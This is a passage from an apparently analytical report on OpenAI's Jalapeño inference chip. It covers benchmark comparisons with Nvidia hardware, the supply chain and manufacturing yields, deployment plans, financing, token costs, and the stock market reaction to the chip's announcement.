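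SemiAnalysis compared OpenAI's results for Jalapeño with Rubin measurements that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, had published in July. OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Rubin. Jalapeño with STP produced more answer tokens per megawatt than Rubin with MTP, and about as many per dollar.

CoreWeave had used DeepSeek R1 with the same nominal 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Its Rubin rack was a pre-production sample made by Dell, without a network to other racks. The software used MTP and separate pools of GPUs for prefill and decode. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results independently, but they compared them with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300:

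| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's answer tokens per megawatt compared with the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nearly 2 times |
| About 200 | About 4 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB300 can't reach this speed |

The 5.4-fold lead has the same cause as OpenAI's largest ratios. Ibarra and colleagues explain that at 300 tokens per second per user, the GB300 is at the last setting where it is still barely workable.

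These figures also allow a rough check on SemiAnalysis's ranking. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, where systems reach their highest throughput, Rubin did nearly twice as much per megawatt as a GB300. Jalapeño's peak was 1.5 times that of a GB300 with MTP. This suggests that Rubin may be ahead when the operator wants as many tokens as possible and users can wait. The check is indirect because OpenAI counted prompt tokens and rated chip power, while Ibarra and colleagues counted answer tokens and power from the utility. The difference is hard to resolve because Shan and colleagues discuss the ranking without giving the numbers for each speed.

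Jalapeño has a clearer advantage at high speeds. It reached 700 tokens per second for a single user without MTP. Ibarra and colleagues report Rubin results up to 350 tokens per second per user with MTP, and at that speed Rubin delivered about 70,700 tokens per second per megawatt. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips Jalapeño's fastest run used. Eight chips would need about 10 kilowatts including their share of the surrounding equipment, which would give around 69,000 tokens per second per megawatt before counting the building's cooling and electrical losses. Jalapeño would then have nearly matched Rubin's efficiency at twice the speed. If the run used 32 chips, the figure would be only about 17,000.

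Shan and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that both chips were at an early stage and that these were the best public Rubin results. They expected both chips to improve. CoreWeave called its measurement "a starting point" and said its first GB200 results had improved substantially over the following months. The 25% gain that SemiAnalysis expects from B0 would raise Jalapeño's peak on DeepSeek from 19,641 to about 24,600 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 2.1 times the GB300's.

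### Tests with AI agents

Tests with fixed requests are an increasingly poor guide to how AI systems perform in practice, because agents carry a growing history from one call to the next. NVIDIA reports that SemiAnalysis has moved the test with 8,000-token prompts to "maintenance mode" and now prefers AgentX. AgentX uses recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including the pauses while its tools ran.

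A chip's measured lead can vary widely with the test. With fixed requests on DeepSeek R1, Nvidia's GB300 did up to 40 times as much work per megawatt as the older H200. On AgentX, it did up to 15 times as much with DeepSeek V4 Pro and roughly 80 times as much with Kimi K3. Jalapeño's advantage over the GB300 could likewise grow or shrink with a different test.

Shan and colleagues point out that Nvidia and AMD have already published AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are newer and larger than the models OpenAI tested. In July, Ibarra and colleagues complained that few people still used DeepSeek R1, and they were even more dismissive of GPT-OSS 120B as a test for new hardware. Older models are usually easier to get running on a new chip, so good results on R1 and GPT-OSS are weak evidence of how quickly Jalapeño could handle the newest ones.

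Nvidia has since released agent results for Rubin. On AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia published it. The November results come from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry association MLCommons. In the longer sessions of its coding and office tasks, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.

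For Kimi K3, Nvidia compared these two runs:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per user, including the wait for the first token | 50.4 | 56.2 |

Rubin's lead over the GB300 is about 11 times. The GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, which suggests that it was near the end of its curve, where ratios become large. The power figures come to 3.15 kilowatts per Rubin GPU but only 1.25 per GB300, which is oddly less than the GB300 package's own rating. If the two systems counted power differently, correcting this would probably increase Rubin's lead. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's, so Rubin's is provisional.

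Nvidia reports gains of 5 to 10 times across the three models it tested on MLPerf Endpoints. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) expects further improvements from software. SemiAnalysis's comparison used Rubin results from July, so it may no longer reflect Rubin's performance.

Rubin's 410 tokens per second per kilowatt can't be fairly compared with Jalapeño's 18,195 on Kimi K2.5, because the tests differ in model, request length, speed per user and how they count power. MLPerf Endpoints also checks answer quality more thoroughly. It compares the model's tool calls with reference values and runs a separate test on real programming problems, while SemiAnalysis checked Jalapeño's accuracy with school mathematics.

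Jalapeño's memory is a reason to expect good results with agents. The chip has 216 gigabytes for 700 watts of rated power, or about 310 gigabytes per kilowatt. A Rubin package has 288 gigabytes for 1,800 to 2,300 watts, or at most 160 gigabytes per kilowatt. For the same power, a group of Jalapeños can therefore hold about twice as much model and cache data and read it about twice as fast. No public test has shown whether OpenAI's software can turn this into faster agents.

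## Who makes it, and what could limit supply?

OpenAI has no factories, so Broadcom, TSMC, a memory maker and the Canadian electronics manufacturer Celestica turn its design into working racks. Most of these companies also supply OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI's engineers designed the circuits, and Broadcom turned them into a physical layout. TSMC makes the dies and packages them with the memory. Celestica mounts the packages on boards, assembles the boards into trays, and installs the trays in racks.

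The companies have only partly confirmed who makes Jalapeño. In June, OpenAI named Broadcom and Celestica as partners but didn't mention TSMC or a memory supplier.

| Step | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Physical design, connectivity, network switches | Broadcom | Confirmed by OpenAI and Broadcom |
| Wafers | TSMC | Analysts and press reports |
| Packaging | TSMC | Analysts and press reports |
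| HBM4 | Probably Samsung | Analysts' inference and Korean press reports |
| Boards, trays and racks | Celestica | Confirmed by OpenAI and Celestica |

It is fairly certain that TSMC makes Jalapeño, although this has not been announced. Reuters named TSMC as the manufacturer in 2024, and TechInsights says TSMC made the finished chip.

### Two versions of one process

TSMC makes both of Jalapeño's working dies with its 3-nanometre technology. Shan and colleagues report that the compute die uses a version called N3P and the I/O die uses an older one called N3E. ("3-nanometre" is a marketing name, not the size of any part of a transistor.) TSMC advertises N3P as about 5% faster than N3E at the same power and about 4% denser. Even these small gains help on the compute die, which uses most of the power and has almost no room to grow.

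Shan and colleagues don't explain why the I/O die stayed on N3E. One likely reason is that much of it consists of analog circuits for driving signals over cables, and these circuits benefit little from a denser process. Broadcom may also have already tested N3E versions of them in other products, and reusing those would have helped meet a tight schedule.

### What a reticle-sized die costs

TSMC charges for whole wafers, so the cost of a die depends on how many good ones each wafer contains. A speck of dust or a printing error can ruin a circuit, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, the share of flawless dies is:

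Y = exp(−area × defect density)

A die at the reticle limit covers 8.58 square centimetres. With an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.858 defects, and exp(−0.858) is 0.42, so 42% of dies would be flawless. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 60 dies of this size, so about 25 would be flawless.

Smaller dies waste less silicon. The same wafer could hold about 130 dies of half the size, and 65% of them would be flawless. That makes about 86 good dies, with as much working silicon as 43 full-size ones. This is one reason many chipmakers now build large processors from several dies. Tom's Hardware suggests that OpenAI and Broadcom kept the compute circuits on one die because data takes longer to cross between two.

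OpenAI recovers some of the loss by using dies with a faulty core or memory channel, a practice Shan and colleagues call "yield harvesting". OpenAI hasn't published how many faults a chip can have and still be used.

Suppose cores and memory channels take up 80% of the die and the design includes spares for them. A defect in the other 20% still ruins the die, but 84% of dies have no defect there. The table assumes that each defect disables one core or channel and that a wafer costs $20,000, a round number chosen for illustration.

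| Faulty cores or channels the design can replace | Usable dies | Usable dies per wafer | Silicon cost per usable die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 25 | $790 |
| One | 72% | 43 | $470 |
| Two | 81% | 49 | $410 |

Two spares nearly double the number of usable dies. More spares would add little, because the share of usable dies can't rise above 84%, and each spare takes up space that could be used for something else.

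It isn't clear whether Jalapeño has cores beyond those in its 64 advertised slices or whether some chips will run with fewer. Memory channels are harder to do without because the published 216 gigabytes already use the full capacity of all six stacks. The HBM4 standard divides each stack into 32 channels, which makes 192 in total, or three per slice if OpenAI divided them evenly. Turning one off would reduce the chip's bandwidth by only 0.5% but one slice's bandwidth by a third, and software would have to move some of that slice's data elsewhere.

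### Joining the dies and the memory

TSMC's packaging method is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Shan and colleagues report that the November 2025 tape-out covered the complete CoWoS design, not only the compute die.

The memory is the main reason for using it. Six HBM4 stacks have 12,288 data connections, and the wiring in an ordinary circuit board is far too coarse to fit that many in so little space. In the classic version of CoWoS, TSMC solves this with an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that contains wires but no transistors:

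1. TSMC prints the interposer's wiring with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips.
2. It places the compute die, the I/O die and the memory stacks side by side on the interposer and connects them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. It mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring. Vertical connections through the silicon carry power in and network signals out.

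Newer versions use small silicon bridges between neighbouring dies instead of a full sheet, and OpenAI hasn't said which version Jalapeño uses. Tom's Hardware also spotted two blank pieces of silicon next to the I/O die in the June photographs. Packaging engineers typically add these "dummy" dies, which do no computing, to fill gaps so that the package stays flat as it heats up.

Packaging can limit supply even when dies are plentiful. Based on Tom's Hardware's dimensions, the compute die and six memory stacks cover about 1,560 square millimetres. With the I/O die, the dummies and some space between the parts, the interposer might need 1,800 square millimetres, about twice the reticle limit. About 24 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, so TSMC would need about two interposer wafers to package the 49 usable dies from one compute wafer.

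Mistakes are also more expensive at this stage. If each of the eight working parts has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only 92% of packages will work, and each failure can waste a good compute die and six stacks of scarce memory. Manufacturers therefore test the dies before packaging them.

### What Celestica does

According to Shan and colleagues, Celestica worked with OpenAI to design the whole system, including the accelerator trays, host trays and racks. OpenAI has also built redundancy into the trays, so some faults that factory tests miss shouldn't put a tray out of service.

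Celestica (2026) named OpenAI as a customer on its earnings call in late July, having previously called it only a "digital native customer". Celestica described itself as a "strategic systems partner" to OpenAI and Broadcom for several generations of accelerators, starting with Jalapeño. Broadcom had announced in October 2025 that it would deploy the finished racks. Because Celestica counts OpenAI as its own customer, it is unclear how much of the money for a rack passes through Broadcom.

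On the same call, Celestica's executives described the OpenAI racks as a "several billion dollar" opportunity in 2027, and gave a similar figure for the racks it will build for AMD. Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026) gives the company's latest forecast of total revenue, compared with $21 billion in 2026. If "several" means three to five, OpenAI would account for about 8 to 13% of revenue in 2027. That would make it an important customer, but Celestica's executives also expect large increases in revenue from network switches and other customers' AI systems, so the company's growth doesn't depend on Jalapeño alone.

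Building racks is much less profitable than designing chips. Celestica spends most of its revenue on parts, and its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 11.5% in the second quarter of 2026. The gross margin at Broadcom's semiconductor division was about 68% in late 2025.

Celestica also has to pay for parts and factories before the racks bring in money. *What Celestica (CLS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Kearing, 2026) reports that in the third quarter the company raised $3.45 billion by selling shares, and its inventory grew by $1.1 billion to $4.5 billion. Celestica plans to invest $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027 and expects to spend more cash that year than it takes in. It is also adding capacity in Texas. These preparations serve all its large programs, and Celestica doesn't disclose OpenAI's share of them.

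Celestica already depended on a few buyers. Kearing reports that three customers, which Celestica didn't name, provided 35%, 17% and 14% of its revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI was probably not one of them, because Celestica planned to start delivering racks to OpenAI later in the year. Adding OpenAI could make Celestica less dependent on its largest customer, but it would also tie more of Celestica's spending to a chip that has yet to enter mass production.

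### Where are the bottlenecks?

Celestica's factories are unlikely to be the main constraint. Its executives said in July that they had enough capacity for 2026 and plans to meet demand in 2027, and that "the constraint is really around materials". Customers wanted more than the company forecast it could sell. The executives called the shortages manageable and said they had allowed for them in the forecast. They were speaking about all of Celestica's products, though, and didn't say which parts were short for Jalapeño.

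Nvidia is OpenAI's most important competitor for capacity at TSMC. The compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin are about the same size as Jalapeño's and use the same N3P process, so both chips draw on the same wafer capacity. Both also need advanced packaging. Nvidia buys far more from TSMC than OpenAI does, which probably helps it when capacity is short.

Broadcom gives OpenAI some of the same advantage, because Broadcom is a large TSMC customer and arranged OpenAI's manufacturing capacity. But Broadcom also has to supply Google, Meta and its other custom-chip customers, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of racks containing Google's TPUs. If TSMC can't provide enough wafers or packaging, Broadcom may have to choose between OpenAI and OpenAI's competitors. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has disclosed how much capacity is reserved for Jalapeño.

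Because OpenAI focused on saving electricity, filling a given power budget with Jalapeños takes roughly 30 to 65% more compute dies than filling it with Rubins, and about twice as many memory stacks. Each kilowatt of rated chip power takes 1.4 compute dies for Jalapeño, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for Rubin.

Memory looks like the greater risk. A single rack of 128 Jalapeños needs 768 stacks of HBM4, and only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM in large quantities. Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño is one of the first chips to use HBM4, after Nvidia's and AMD's and ahead of Google's and Amazon's. OpenAI is therefore buying HBM4 while manufacturers are still increasing production, and its competitors will soon need more of it.

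Shan and colleagues think the memory is "likely" from Samsung. *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大，或从HBM延伸至晶圆代工* ("OpenAI's in-house AI chips take another step"; 张, 2026) cites two Korean news outlets that also name Samsung, though Samsung said it couldn't confirm information about customers. In October 2025, OpenAI and Samsung signed a letter of intent for Samsung to supply memory to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Samsung estimated then that OpenAI might eventually need up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month. The letter is not a purchase order, and the estimate covers far more than Jalapeño. Also in October 2025, Converge Digest wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI had signed a multi-year agreement with Samsung specifically for HBM4.

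Nvidia wants Samsung's memory too. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reports that the head of Nvidia and the head of Samsung's chip business met in June to discuss HBM4E, the next version of HBM4, and later generations, and that Nvidia already had samples.

A month later, Samsung signed a memorandum with Broadcom that the companies valued at more than $200 billion through 2030. It covers HBM for Broadcom's next accelerators, chip manufacturing at 2 nanometres and below, and packaging, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* ("Samsung Electronics and Broadcom in 290-trillion-won AI chip partnership"). This could help OpenAI obtain memory for later chips, but Broadcom would have to divide the supply among its customers. The agreement is also less firm than the $200 billion figure suggests, since Telecompaper's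 *Samsung and Broadcom expand chip collaboration for AI infrastructure* reports that Samsung "will pursue" the supply of HBM.

### Could Samsung replace TSMC?

TSMC's advanced factories and packaging plants are concentrated in Taiwan, where a major earthquake or a Chinese blockade could stop production of Jalapeño. Buying more Nvidia or AMD chips would be a poor backup, because both companies also rely on TSMC. Using Samsung memory would reduce the number of parts that come from Taiwan, but the memory is useless without compute dies and packaging.

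In September 2026, OpenAI raised the possibility of a second manufacturer when Harrison Kim, who runs its Korean business, told reporters in Seoul that the company had made progress with Samsung on "joint production and research" for its next chips. OpenAI didn't specify whether Samsung would be a second source for Jalapeño or make a different processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. 张 warns that it is too early to conclude that Samsung has won an order, since neither company has disclosed a manufacturing process or a quantity.

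Samsung making a later chip is more plausible than Samsung making Jalapeño. Its transistors and design rules differ from TSMC's, so engineers could keep most of Jalapeño's RTL but would have to redo the physical layout, check its timing again and pay for new masks. That would be a lot of work for a chip whose successor is already far along in development. For a new generation, OpenAI could plan for Samsung from the start and possibly buy wafers, memory and packaging from one company.

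OpenAI would also have competition there. 张 reports that Anthropic is in early talks with Samsung about making a custom chip on Samsung's 2-nanometre process. According to Tech Times, Nvidia has discussed having Samsung manufacture its LP40 inference chip.

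## When will it be deployed, in what numbers and at what cost?

In June 2026, OpenAI told Axios that Jalapeño chips would start handling customer queries later that year. As of December 5, the company had not announced that they were doing so. Neither its June nor its August announcement named a site for the first racks.

Hock Tan told investors on September 2 that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on August 2 and that shipments would continue in the next one (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The chips shipped in the summer were probably engineering samples. Tan spoke of "production shipments" only for Google's and Meta's chips, and a week before the call Shan and colleagues had written that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond samples. Broadcom's next results are due on December 9.

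The companies' statements have become more specific since June:

| Date | Who | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | OpenAI | Initial deployment by the end of 2026 |
| June 24 | Hock Tan | Gigawatt-scale data centers "beginning in 2026" |
| August 25 | OpenAI | A limited number of systems in 2026, more in 2027 |
| August 25 | Shan and colleagues | Production rises gradually in 2027, with most output late in the year |
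| September 2 | Hock Tan | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, more than 5 gigawatts in 2028 |

OpenAI told Axios in August that it expected to deploy a limited number of systems. A few racks in December would fulfil the June promise, but would be far less than anyone expected who read Tan's statement as a forecast of gigawatts in 2026. Those racks may also still be partly a test. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data center partners through January and trying to shorten the time between a rack's arrival and its first use.

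By 2027, Tan may mean Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends around the start of November. He told analysts on the September call that the company's outlook refers to fiscal years. If most Jalapeños are produced late in calendar 2027, part of the 1.3 gigawatts could fall into fiscal 2028 even if production is on schedule.

### How many chips is a gigawatt?

A pair of racks holds 128 Jalapeños and draws about 161 kilowatts, so dividing a power budget by 161 kilowatts and multiplying by 128 gives the number of chips it can power. Each chip needs six stacks of HBM4.

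| Power for the racks | Rack pairs | Jalapeños | HBM4 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 megawatts (one full 16-rack system) | 16 | 2,048 | 12,300 |
| 100 megawatts | 620 | 80,000 | 480,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | 6,200 | 800,000 | 4.8 million |
| 1.3 gigawatts | 8,100 | 1.03 million | 6.2 million |
| 10 gigawatts | 62,000 | 8 million | 48 million |

These numbers leave out the building's cooling and electrical losses. If those add 20%, a gigawatt from the utility runs about 660,000 chips. An operator who also reserves the full 180 kilowatts for each pair of racks can run only about 590,000. The companies haven't said how they count gigawatts.

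Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, which is one thirteenth of the plan for 2027 and 1% of the 10 gigawatts in the October 2025 agreement. A single 2,048-chip system, a plausible first installation, would be 0.2% of the plan for 2027.

The late ramp would also require fast installation at the end of 2027. If half of that year's 1.3 gigawatts arrived in the last three months, OpenAI and its partners would have to install about 44 pairs of racks a day.

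Tan said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2028, made up of Jalapeño and its successor. That is a forecast, whereas Tan had described the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as "a contractual commitment" on Broadcom's June earnings call. If both years go to plan, less than 4 gigawatts of the 10-gigawatt agreement would remain for 2029, when it is due to finish.

Broadcom's revenue forecast suggests that some of its customers' plans will slip. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the plans Tan had described for all customers and got about 30 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028. Broadcom forecasts about $345 billion of AI revenue for those two years. Tan put Broadcom's sales at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so that revenue would cover only 11.5 to 17 gigawatts. Tan said that not all 30 gigawatts would necessarily go into production in that period, because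 customers might not have data centers ready. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that construction delays and memory shortages could hold customers back. The forecast doesn't show how much of the shortfall, if any, would be OpenAI's.

### Who buys the chips, and where will they go?

When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement in October 2025, they hadn't worked out how OpenAI would pay for it, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* (May 2026). The first phase would cost around $18 billion. Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. Microsoft had not agreed at that point.

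Under this plan, Microsoft would install its share in its own data centers and rent the chips back to OpenAI. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag* quotes a person involved in the talks who said a commitment from Microsoft would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back. If the first phase is the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027, 40% of that would be about 410,000 chips.

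OpenAI's Sachin Katti told colleagues in an internal message that depending on Microsoft was "financially unattractive", but that OpenAI would do so only for the first chip. OpenAI was going ahead for strategic reasons. A company that rents its own chips from a cloud provider also pays for the provider's profit, which would reduce the savings from designing them.

In OpenAI's June announcement, Tan named "Microsoft and other partners" as hosts of the planned data centers. Neither that announcement nor the later ones confirmed a 40% purchase. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is also working with neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators.

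Microsoft could have its own reason to buy Jalapeños, because it is one of the few companies that could find another use for them if OpenAI stopped renting them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's chip and hardware research through 2030. He planned to help bring OpenAI's designs into production and then extend them, according to investingLive's *Microsoft taps OpenAI chip designs to boost in-house AI hardware development* (2025).

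In June, Broadcom (2026) set up a second source of money, the AI XPV Platform, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of custom chips through 2028 for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. The two large transactions announced since then, $35 billion in June and $63 billion in October, are both for Anthropic.

OpenAI's financing might work like the October transaction described in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). In that deal, a new company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows money, buys chips and network equipment from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic. The first-lien lenders have first claim on the equipment if the new company defaults. Broadcom supports the equipment's residual value (what it is still worth later) up to the amount of the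 first-lien loans.

Suppose such a company still owes its first-lien lenders $6 billion when the customer stops paying, and the used chips are worth only $4 billion. Under a simple guarantee, Broadcom would pay the remaining $2 billion, though the real terms may differ. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, called such guarantees "modest" and low-risk. But an analyst on the September call pointed out that Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first $35 billion transaction was about $29 billion, and Thuener confirmed that this was still the figure.

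Jalapeños would be worse collateral than TPUs. Several companies already use TPUs, so a lender might be able to lease them to someone else. Only OpenAI has the software to run Jalapeño, and it has no plans to offer the chip to others. That makes a guarantee from Broadcom or a purchase by Microsoft more important to lenders. OpenAI's credit is also harder to assess than Anthropic's. Tan told analysts that Anthropic was on its way to a stock market listing, which would change its credit standing, while there was "less clarity" about OpenAI.

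### What goes into the cost of a token?

The price of a chip is only part of what an operator pays. Total cost of ownership also includes interest, the building, electricity and maintenance over the equipment's life:

cost per token = total cost per year ÷ tokens produced per year

The table gives an example for one gigawatt of Jalapeño racks. The hardware price is the top of Tan's range, and the other assumptions are round numbers chosen for illustration. The example leaves out maintenance and staff.

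| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $30 billion, used for five years | $6.0 billion | 70% |
| Interest | 8% on an average debt of $15 billion | $1.2 billion | 14% |
| Building | $12 billion, used for 15 years | $0.8 billion | 9% |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Total | | $8.6 billion | 100% |

At Jalapeño's peak throughput on Kimi K2.5 in the August tests, 800,000 chips would process about 10 billion tokens per second. If they were busy half the time, a million tokens would cost about 5 cents. One token in nine belonged to an answer in those tests, so assigning the whole cost to the answers gives about 49 cents per million answer tokens. Serving each user faster, at 182 tokens per second, cuts throughput to 37% of its peak and raises the cost to about $1.31 per million answer tokens.

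Electricity makes up 7% of the total cost in this example, so OpenAI's limited power supply is a stronger reason to save energy than the power bill. If the B0 revision does 25% more work per watt and a gigawatt of it costs the same, the cost per token falls by 20%.

### Does Jalapeño halve the cost?

Tan said on the September call that Jalapeño can run leading models "at half the cost of a GPU". He gave no calculation, and his company, Broadcom, sells the chip. When Rasgon put Broadcom's revenue at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $40 billion for a competitor, Tan replied that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs.

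His own figure of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt doesn't support that, because it is 50 to 75% of $40 billion. Rasgon got his lower number by dividing Broadcom's revenue by all 30 gigawatts, including those that Tan didn't expect to be ready in time. The two companies' figures may also cover different equipment, since Tan noted that Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply the memory for the host servers. The Information's estimate for 10 gigawatts is up to $180 billion, or $18 billion per gigawatt, but it covers only chip production.

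The comparison by Shan and colleagues is much less favourable. It put Jalapeño almost level with Rubin in answer tokens per dollar of total cost, though ahead in answer tokens per megawatt. Their detailed cost breakdown is part of a model that SemiAnalysis sells separately, but the two findings fit together in only one way:

tokens per dollar = tokens per megawatt ÷ dollars per megawatt

If both findings hold at the same speed per user, a megawatt of Jalapeño must cost more than a megawatt of Rubin, not half as much. This is possible because Jalapeño needs about twice as many HBM4 stacks for the same power. Tan may have been comparing Jalapeño with an older GPU, or counting only the parts that Broadcom sells.

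Speculative decoding could still make his claim true in practice. SemiAnalysis's comparison used it on Rubin but not on Jalapeño. If it doubled Jalapeño's token output on the same hardware, Jalapeño's cost per token would fall to half of Rubin's July figure. Shan and colleagues expect a larger gain, but Rubin's software has also improved since July.

Some of the saving on a custom chip comes from Broadcom's lower gross margin. For any supplier:

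price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Thuener put the gross margin of Broadcom's semiconductor division at 67%, correcting an earlier figure of 76%. At 67%, equipment that costs $100 to make sells for about $303. If Nvidia's margin is 75%, as assumed here, the same equipment would sell for $400, so buying from Broadcom would save 24%. Custom accelerators probably earn less than the division's average. If their margin were 55%, the price would be $222, a saving of 44%. Broadcom's lower margin could explain much of a halved price, but probably not all of it.

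OpenAI also has to pay for Jalapeño's design directly, while Nvidia's customers pay for design work through the price of each chip. If the design cost $1 billion (an invented figure), it would add $12,500 to the cost of each chip over the first 80,000, but $1,000 over a million. The financial case for Jalapeño therefore depends on the large volumes planned for late 2027 and beyond.

### The second and third generations

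In August, OpenAI said that a third generation was already "taking shape". A week later, Tan said the second generation was approaching tape-out and the third was in development. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was preparing to tape out the second chip. The companies haven't published specifications for either generation.

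Jalapeño's first deployment is planned for about 13 months after its tape-out. If the second chip was taped out in late 2026 and takes as long, it will reach data centers around the start of 2028. That would fit Tan's forecast of a mix of both generations that year. Most Jalapeños would then arrive only months before the second chip.

OpenAI could keep using the older chips, but electricity is scarce, and at some point it may get more computing from a site by replacing them. Replacing them early would be expensive. In the example above, using the hardware for three years instead of five raises its yearly cost from $6 billion to $10 billion, and the total yearly cost by almost half. A much better successor would also lower the value of the chips that secure lenders' loans.

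Tan expects Broadcom's sales per gigawatt to stay between $20 billion and $30 billion in later generations. He said each new chip will cost more but also draw more power, so fewer will fit in a gigawatt. The 10-gigawatt agreement will therefore probably involve far fewer than 8 million chips.

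## How did the stock market react?

Broadcom's shares barely moved when it unveiled Jalapeño with OpenAI. They closed at $380.15 on June 23, 2026, the day before the announcement, according to Google Finance. Two days later they closed at $378.91, down 0.3%, a price calculated from the next day's change on The Motley Fool's Broadcom price page (2026). *Nasdaq's Quarter-End Chip Surge Is the Cleanest Tell of Q2 2026* reports a close of $377.75 on June 30, within 1% of the price before the announcement. By contrast, Broadcom's shares gained about 9% in a day when the two companies announced their partnership in October 2025.

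OpenAI was not publicly traded in June, so investors could respond only by trading shares of its suppliers and their competitors. Broadcom and Celestica, which builds the racks, had the most to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators that Jalapeño could replace. TSMC had little at stake, because it makes chips for Nvidia and AMD as well as for OpenAI.

### June 24 and 25

Chip stocks were falling before the announcement. On June 23, Nvidia fell 4.2%, AMD 5.8% and Broadcom 3.1% on doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off (Couto, 2026, *US Stocks Close Lower on Tech Selloff*). The table shows changes in closing prices on the next two days.

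| | June 24 | June 25 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −0.1% | −0.01% |
| Nasdaq composite (mostly technology) | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −0.2% | +3.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.3% | −3.5% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −0.4% | +15.7% |

The broad index figures come from AP's *US stocks end mixed, weighed down by more losses for tech giants* (2026) and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/25/2026* (2026). The semiconductor figures come from the June 24 and June 25 editions of *Stock Market Update* (2026) by Briefing.com, a market news service. CommBank's *Wall St split as slide in big tech hits Nasdaq* (2026) puts the semiconductor index's June 25 gain slightly lower, at 3.2%.

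Broadcom's shares were up 0.56% in premarket trading on June 24, but other chip stocks were also recovering from the previous day's fall. Broadcom's shares were flat during the session, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*, a stock note on the announcement. Prices during the day were a poor guide to the close that week. On June 25, for example, the semiconductor index lost an opening gain of more than 5% before recovering part of it.

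Nvidia's stock rose slightly at most on June 24, when only one of the seven largest technology stocks gained. It fell by somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% on June 25, while chip stocks as a group rose. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Alphabet also fell, so Nvidia's drop may have been a response to high memory prices rather than a delayed reaction to Jalapeño. Those prices had lifted Micron's profits far above analysts' expectations, and they raise costs for companies that buy memory, including Nvidia, which buys a great deal of it. Apple and Microsoft both announced price increases.

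Several other announcements that week affected the same companies:

- Qualcomm said on June 24 that it would buy Modular for about $3.9 billion. Modular's software runs AI models on different makers' chips, so it competes with Nvidia's CUDA, as Nusca pointed out.
- SK Hynix, one of the three large makers of HBM, announced plans the same day to raise more than $29 billion through a US share listing.
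- Cerebras, whose chips OpenAI was already using for inference, fell 19.6% on June 24 after forecasting lower profit margins in its first report as a listed company.

Cerebras's fall is the hardest to interpret because Jalapeño could take over some of the work OpenAI gives the company. But the profit forecast is enough to explain a large fall, and the daily price doesn't separate its effect from the chip's. CommBank's *Wall street mixed at close as tech shares drag* (2026) says OpenAI's chip was "also weighing on sentiment" that day. Briefing.com explained the same session's losses without mentioning the chip.

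### Separating the news from the market

To estimate how much of a price move comes from company news, financial economists subtract the part that the wider market would explain:

abnormal return = stock's return − (beta × index's return)

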